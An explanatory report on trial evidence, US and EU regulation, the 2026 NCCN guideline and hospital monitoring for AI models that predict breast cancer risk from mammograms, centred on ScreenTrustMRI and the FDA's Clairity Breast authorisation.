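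The three component scores partly explain why a particular woman was in the top category, but nobody could have named the pattern that put her there. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the score for future risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for signs of cancer. The detection result hardly needed a fuller explanation, because radiologists saw a lesion on the MRI and a biopsy confirmed what it was. An explanation could still be useful, because some of the mammograms showed subtle signs in hindsight. The researchers plan to test whether radiologists could have recognised these signs. If radiologists could find such cancers by looking again at mammograms with high scores, some women might not need an MRI.

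### When an intermediate outcome is enough

Detecting cancers, as in ScreenTrustMRI, is an intermediate outcome: it should lead to better health but isn't itself a benefit to the patient. Trials with intermediate outcomes are smaller and faster. Such trials are acceptable if earlier trials in similar patients have shown that acting on the finding helps, and if the action does little harm when the model is wrong. A program that detects an irregular heartbeat with a proven treatment could meet both conditions, but a model used to withhold treatment could not, because the harm would appear only in the final outcome.

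Even with an intermediate outcome, researchers have to compare the groups as randomised. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by Hill and colleagues in England, in which a model identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, for testing. Doctors diagnosed it or a related disorder in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the intervention group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who had the tests, the figure was 9.41%. But people who agree to tests may differ from those who don't, so comparing 9.41% with 4.93% is no longer a randomised comparison.

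For breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a better intermediate outcome than the number of cancers found. Interval cancers cause symptoms after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. In the DENSE trial, inviting women to have an MRI halved the rate of interval cancers. The rate was more than 80% lower among women who had the scan, but only the comparison between invited and uninvited women was randomised.

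### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The pathologist is right that the tissue is cancer, but the woman has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she didn't need. Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose.

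Researchers can estimate the number of overdiagnosed cancers by following both arms of a trial for many years. Suppose MRI finds 50 more cancers in 10,000 women than mammography finds in another 10,000. If MRI only brought the diagnoses forward, the mammography group should catch up as its tumours grow. If that group is still 20 behind after 15 years, about 20 of the 50 were overdiagnosed. This works only if both groups have the same screening after the trial, because later MRIs in the mammography group would uncover harmless tumours there too.

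Salim and colleagues estimate that, in a population large enough to supply 559 women with top scores, ordinary care would have found 57 cancers by the next screening round. Their 36 cancers were 63% of that total. The calculation assumes that ordinary care would have found all 36 within about two years. Most of the tumours were invasive, which makes this more likely but doesn't establish it. A model can make the problem worse if its developers count every registered cancer as an equal success. Slow-growing tumours stay visible on mammograms for longer, so the model may become especially good at finding them.

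The main outcome of ScreenTrustMRI, the number of advanced cancers in each randomised group within 27 months, is a better test. Advanced cancers are defined as interval cancers, cancers that have spread to the lymph nodes and invasive tumours above a certain size, which the paper gives as 15 mm in one place and 2 cm in another. Finding harmless tumours can't reduce the number of advanced cancers, so a lower number in the MRI group would be evidence of benefit. But the trial is small for this purpose. If 3% of the control group developed an advanced cancer, detecting a fall to 1% with 80% power would require about 760 women per arm. The trial has about 650 per arm, and 104 of the women assigned to MRI never had the scan.

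## Authorisation, guidelines and monitoring

Regulators sometimes authorise software without waiting for trials like ScreenTrustMRI. In May 2025 the FDA authorised the first program that predicts breast cancer from a mammogram, based on a study of past images. Under American law, the regulation of some software depends on whether doctors can review its reasoning, but this doesn't apply to software that reads images.

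### When American law asks for reasons

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
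- It works with medical information of the kind found in patient records and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
- It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the program.

Mirai fails the first condition for exemption because it analyses mammograms. Any program that does this is a device, however well its developer can explain it, so AsymMirai would not be exempt either, even with its red box.

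The fourth condition can be decisive for models that use only records. The FDA recommends that the developer list the inputs and describe in plain language how it built and tested the program, on which patients and with what results. The program should also show the doctor which data are missing and other facts relevant to her patient. The developer may summarise its method as machine learning, at a level of detail that suits the user. A doctor therefore need not be able to recalculate the result, although the FDA says it helps to understand how the logic applied to her patient.

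In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses the written mammography report and other parts of the record, but not the images, to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor can't see which inputs it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

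Developers may be tempted to meet the last requirement by adding a chart of SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a chart can be no better than a guess about how the model behaves. Under the guidance, developers aren't asked to test whether the chart is faithful to the model, so a committee should test this itself.

Urgent decisions also fail the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Applied to the models discussed so far, the rules give roughly this result:

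| Model | Main inputs | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, MAARS | Mammograms, heart MRI | Device | Analyses images |
| ECG mortality alert | ECG | Device | Analyses a signal |
| CONCERN | Nursing records | Probably a device | Warns of urgent deterioration |
| Pancreatic cancer model | Diagnosis codes | Uncertain | Depends on whether doctors can review the basis |
| Ten-year cardiovascular equation | Eight facts | Device rules probably not enforced | Doctors can review it, and the decision isn't urgent |

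The last row reflects a change of policy. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if the program meets the other conditions. The FDA would still regulate a program that predicts an event within 24 hours.

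The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA revised it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Guidance doesn't bind the FDA, and another revision could come just as quickly. The FDA has not checked the accuracy of exempt programs, and a hospital that buys one should get the developer's reasons for the exemption in writing.

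### The Clairity Breast authorisation

The FDA (2025) authorised Clairity's program, marketed as Clairity Breast, under the name Allix5. The program estimates five-year breast cancer risk from the four standard mammogram views. The FDA used its De Novo route, for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. This put the program in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and set "special controls" that every later product of the same type must meet. Later companies can use a shorter route, the 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent. Lunit filed a 510(k) for its own mammogram risk model in December 2025 (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

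Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Clairity ran its program on 77,511 past mammograms from 44,112 women at five sites that had supplied no training data. Biopsies confirmed cancer within five years of 1,723 of the mammograms. The AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.72), above the required 0.64, which was based on published results for traditional risk formulas. Clairity did not have to run those formulas on the same women, so we can't tell from the study how much better the program is than Tyrer-Cuzick.

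The FDA also asked for results without "current cancers", those that a biopsy confirmed within 90 days of a mammogram the radiologist had already found suspicious. Only 439 mammograms fell into this group, but they were a quarter of those followed by cancer, and removing them made a large difference:

| | All mammograms | Without current cancers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all women | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| AUC, White women | 0.73 | 0.68 |
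| AUC, Black women | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Average predicted risk, top tenth of scores | 9.05% | 8.65% |
| Observed risk, top tenth of scores | 9.19% | 5.73% |

The right-hand column matters more to a clinic because doctors are meant to consider the score after the radiologist has read the mammogram. If the reading was normal, a score of about 9% corresponds to a real risk of about 6%. The program's high scores are well calibrated overall only because they include women whose cancers the radiologist had already seen. The FDA required a warning that scores above 5% may be much too high. It also argued that the error should rarely change care, because these women would be above the usual thresholds anyway. That is true of a decision about MRI, but the difference between 9% and 6% matters more to a woman weighing the side effects of a preventive drug.

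The results for subgroups are weaker than the overall results. Clairity did not demonstrate acceptable calibration in Asian women, women under 50, women aged 65 and over or women with breast implants. When current cancers were excluded, it also did not demonstrate acceptable calibration in Black or Hispanic women, and the AUC for Black women had an interval of 0.59 to 0.66, which includes values below the goal. Some of these groups were small, and a failure to demonstrate calibration doesn't prove that the predicted risks are wrong. Still, a hospital that serves many Black women should test the program on its own archive before using it.

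Clairity also tested repeatability by altering 102 examinations to imitate the differences between repeated mammograms. It found an intraclass correlation of 98%, but this measure is high whenever patients differ greatly from one another. The predicted risks changed by an average of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.2. A woman with a risk of 1.6% could therefore easily cross a threshold of 1.7% on a second mammogram. The summary does not report how many women crossed a threshold, so a committee should ask Clairity.

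The special controls require most of these checks. A manufacturer must plan its analysis in advance, use independent and representative test data, and report discrimination and calibration by site, demographic group and imaging system. It must also show that the output is reproducible across equipment and patient positions, state the program's limitations on the label, and monitor the program's performance after sale.

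The controls require the manufacturer to give the FDA a technical description of the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs, but they do not require anyone to tell a doctor why a particular woman received her score. London would accept this lack of explanation, but he would also want a trial showing that women do better when their doctors have the score. The FDA did not require such a trial. The program's authorised use excludes care recommendations, so guideline panels and hospitals have to decide what to do with a score.

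### Updates and disclosure

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change to an authorised program that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan avoids this review for changes the FDA has agreed to in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks each could create. For example, a developer might plan to retrain its model for a new scanner and release the new version only if the AUC and calibration stay within stated limits. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) classifies one type of imaging software with such a plan as class II.

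The order for Allix5 contains no change control plan. A hospital should ask for notice before each update even if a product has such a plan, because the hospital's own validation covers only the version it tested.

Since January 2025, separate federal rules have required vendors of certified electronic health record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and any external validation. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping this requirement. In case it is dropped, hospitals can require the same information in their purchase contracts, which would also cover tools from other suppliers.

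### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to predict an individual patient's disease is a medical device, whether it analyses images or records, and even if a doctor can review its reasoning. If doctors use its output for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is at least in class IIa, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. A model that helps doctors decide who gets a defibrillator would probably be in class IIb or III, because a mistake could lead to needless surgery or a preventable death.

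The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need this independent assessment. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to state its accuracy and known limitations in the instructions. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance and can disregard its output or stop the system. Good validation data and training could meet both duties, and neither article requires an account of how the model reached each score.

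Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes emergency triage of patients but not medical devices in general, so a woman with a high mammogram score usually has no right to an explanation under this article.

The 2026 Omnibus delayed these duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital planning for 2028 should check the outcome of that proposal.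 Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation applies in full.

### The 2026 cancer network guideline

In April 2026 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) accepted image-based programs as a primary way to assess breast cancer risk. Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Updates Breast Cancer Guidelines to Include AI-Based Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that women aged 35 or older are now classed as at "increased risk" if their five-year risk is 1.7% or more. For these women, the guideline suggests considering extra imaging and discussing preventive drugs and lifestyle changes. Doctors can identify these women with either an image-based program or the Gail model, an older formula based on a questionnaire, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*.

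These women can "consider" MRI, whereas it is recommended for women with extremely dense breasts or a lifetime risk of at least 20 to 25%, according to DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*.

The threshold is much older than the programs. In the 1990s, a trial of the preventive drug tamoxifen enrolled women under 60 whose five-year risk on the Gail model was at least 1.66%. That trial supports offering a drug at about this level of risk, but it is not evidence for or against offering MRI. The closest trial evidence on MRI comes from ScreenTrustMRI, which selected women with scores in the top 6.9%.

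A threshold of 1.7% would include far more women than that. In Clairity's study, the average prediction was 1.68% in the fourth tenth of scores and 1.99% in the fifth, so about six in ten mammograms would have been above the threshold. Of every 1,000 mammograms, those 600 would have included about 21 of the 26 that were followed by cancer, excluding cancers already present. If a hospital accepts 58 false alarms per cancer, using the score is slightly better than offering MRI to everyone, with a net benefit of about 11 per 1,000 compared with 9.

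The same five-year risk also corresponds to different lifetime risks at different ages. According to DenseBreast-info, a lifetime risk of 20% corresponds to a five-year risk of 1.34% at ages 40 to 44 and 10.85% at ages 70 to 74. A woman of 42 with a score of 1.7% therefore exceeds the older criterion for MRI, while a woman of 72 with the same score is far below it. A hospital short of MRI appointments could reasonably use both criteria.

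The evidence for the programs themselves is about how well they predict risk. DenseBreast-info describes them as slightly more accurate than standard risk models. NCCN grades its recommendations 2A unless it states otherwise, which means the panel agreed based on lower-level evidence. A committee should look up the grade and the studies cited for each action, because support for a risk score doesn't automatically extend to the scan recommended because of it. The committee should also note that the guideline starts at age 35, although Clairity did not demonstrate good calibration in women under 50.

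### Monitoring after approval

The FDA requires Clairity to look for changes in performance and tell users about them. Its plan covers changes to mammography machines and statistics from individual sites. But the hospital knows first that it has bought a new scanner or changed its billing codes, and only the hospital knows what its doctors do with the scores. It therefore needs its own schedule. The limits below are a starting point for a mammogram model, and a hospital should adjust them to its size:

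| What to track | How often | Investigate if | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a stored set of examinations | After every update to the program, scanner or server | Any patient crosses the threshold | The developer can't explain the changes |
| Rejected images and missing inputs | Weekly | The share doubles | Images from an unsupported machine receive scores |
| Share of women above the threshold, in total and by scanner | Monthly | It leaves the expected range | It stays outside for two months without a known cause |
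| Scans offered, accepted and completed after high scores | Quarterly | Follow-up falls or differs between groups | Women with high scores aren't receiving the agreed care |
| Predicted and observed cancers | Yearly | The ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.25 | The error would change many decisions and nobody can correct it |
| The same ratio by age, ethnicity and scanner | Yearly, adding up the years | One group differs clearly from the rest | The program misleads doctors about that group (suspend it for them) |

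The expected range for the monthly percentage of women above the threshold depends on the number of patients. If 60% are normally above it and the clinic reads 1,000 mammograms a month, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Three standard errors either way gives a range of about 55% to 65%. For one scanner with 250 mammograms a month, the range widens to about 51% to 69%. In either case, about one month in 370 would fall outside the range by chance.

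A model that uses records needs different counts, such as codes per patient, tests per day and the delay before results arrive. The hospital should compare these before and after any change in billing rules or laboratory routine. A sudden change in the counts can reveal a shift in the model's care-process signals long before outcome data would.

Calibration takes much longer to check. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and 0.5% of them are diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. The clinic needs two years of patients to collect 100 cancers, and a third year to follow up the last patients. Clairity Breast gives only a five-year risk, so the clinic also needs a one-year figure for comparison. It can get one by running the program on old mammograms and counting the cancers diagnosed within a year at each score level.

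Before the model goes live, the hospital should name one person who can switch it off without needing approval, and decide what doctors will use if it is switched off. For breast cancer risk, that could be the Tyrer-Cuzick model.

Even a perfect record of outcomes becomes hard to interpret once doctors act on the scores. Suppose 1,000 women have a correctly predicted risk of 4%, and half of them take a drug that halves it. About 30 will develop cancer instead of 40, and the model will seem to overestimate risk by a third. If the hospital "corrects" the prediction to 3%, later women with the same real risk may not be offered the drug. MRI has the opposite effect at first, through the verification bias described earlier. (Self-fulfilling predictions are an extreme case of the same problem.)

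The hospital should therefore record what each woman was offered and what she accepted, and review those records before recalibrating the model. Predictions are easier to check for women below the threshold, since they didn't receive extra care because of their score, but their outcomes can't show whether the high predictions are right.

A shortage of MRI appointments allows a better solution. If six in ten women qualify for a scan and the hospital can scan only one in ten, it could give priority to the women at highest risk and allocate the remaining places by lottery. The women who enter the lottery but don't get a place then form a fair comparison group. Their outcomes show whether the predictions are still accurate without MRI, and comparing their rate of advanced cancer with that of the women who got a place through the lottery shows whether the scans help.
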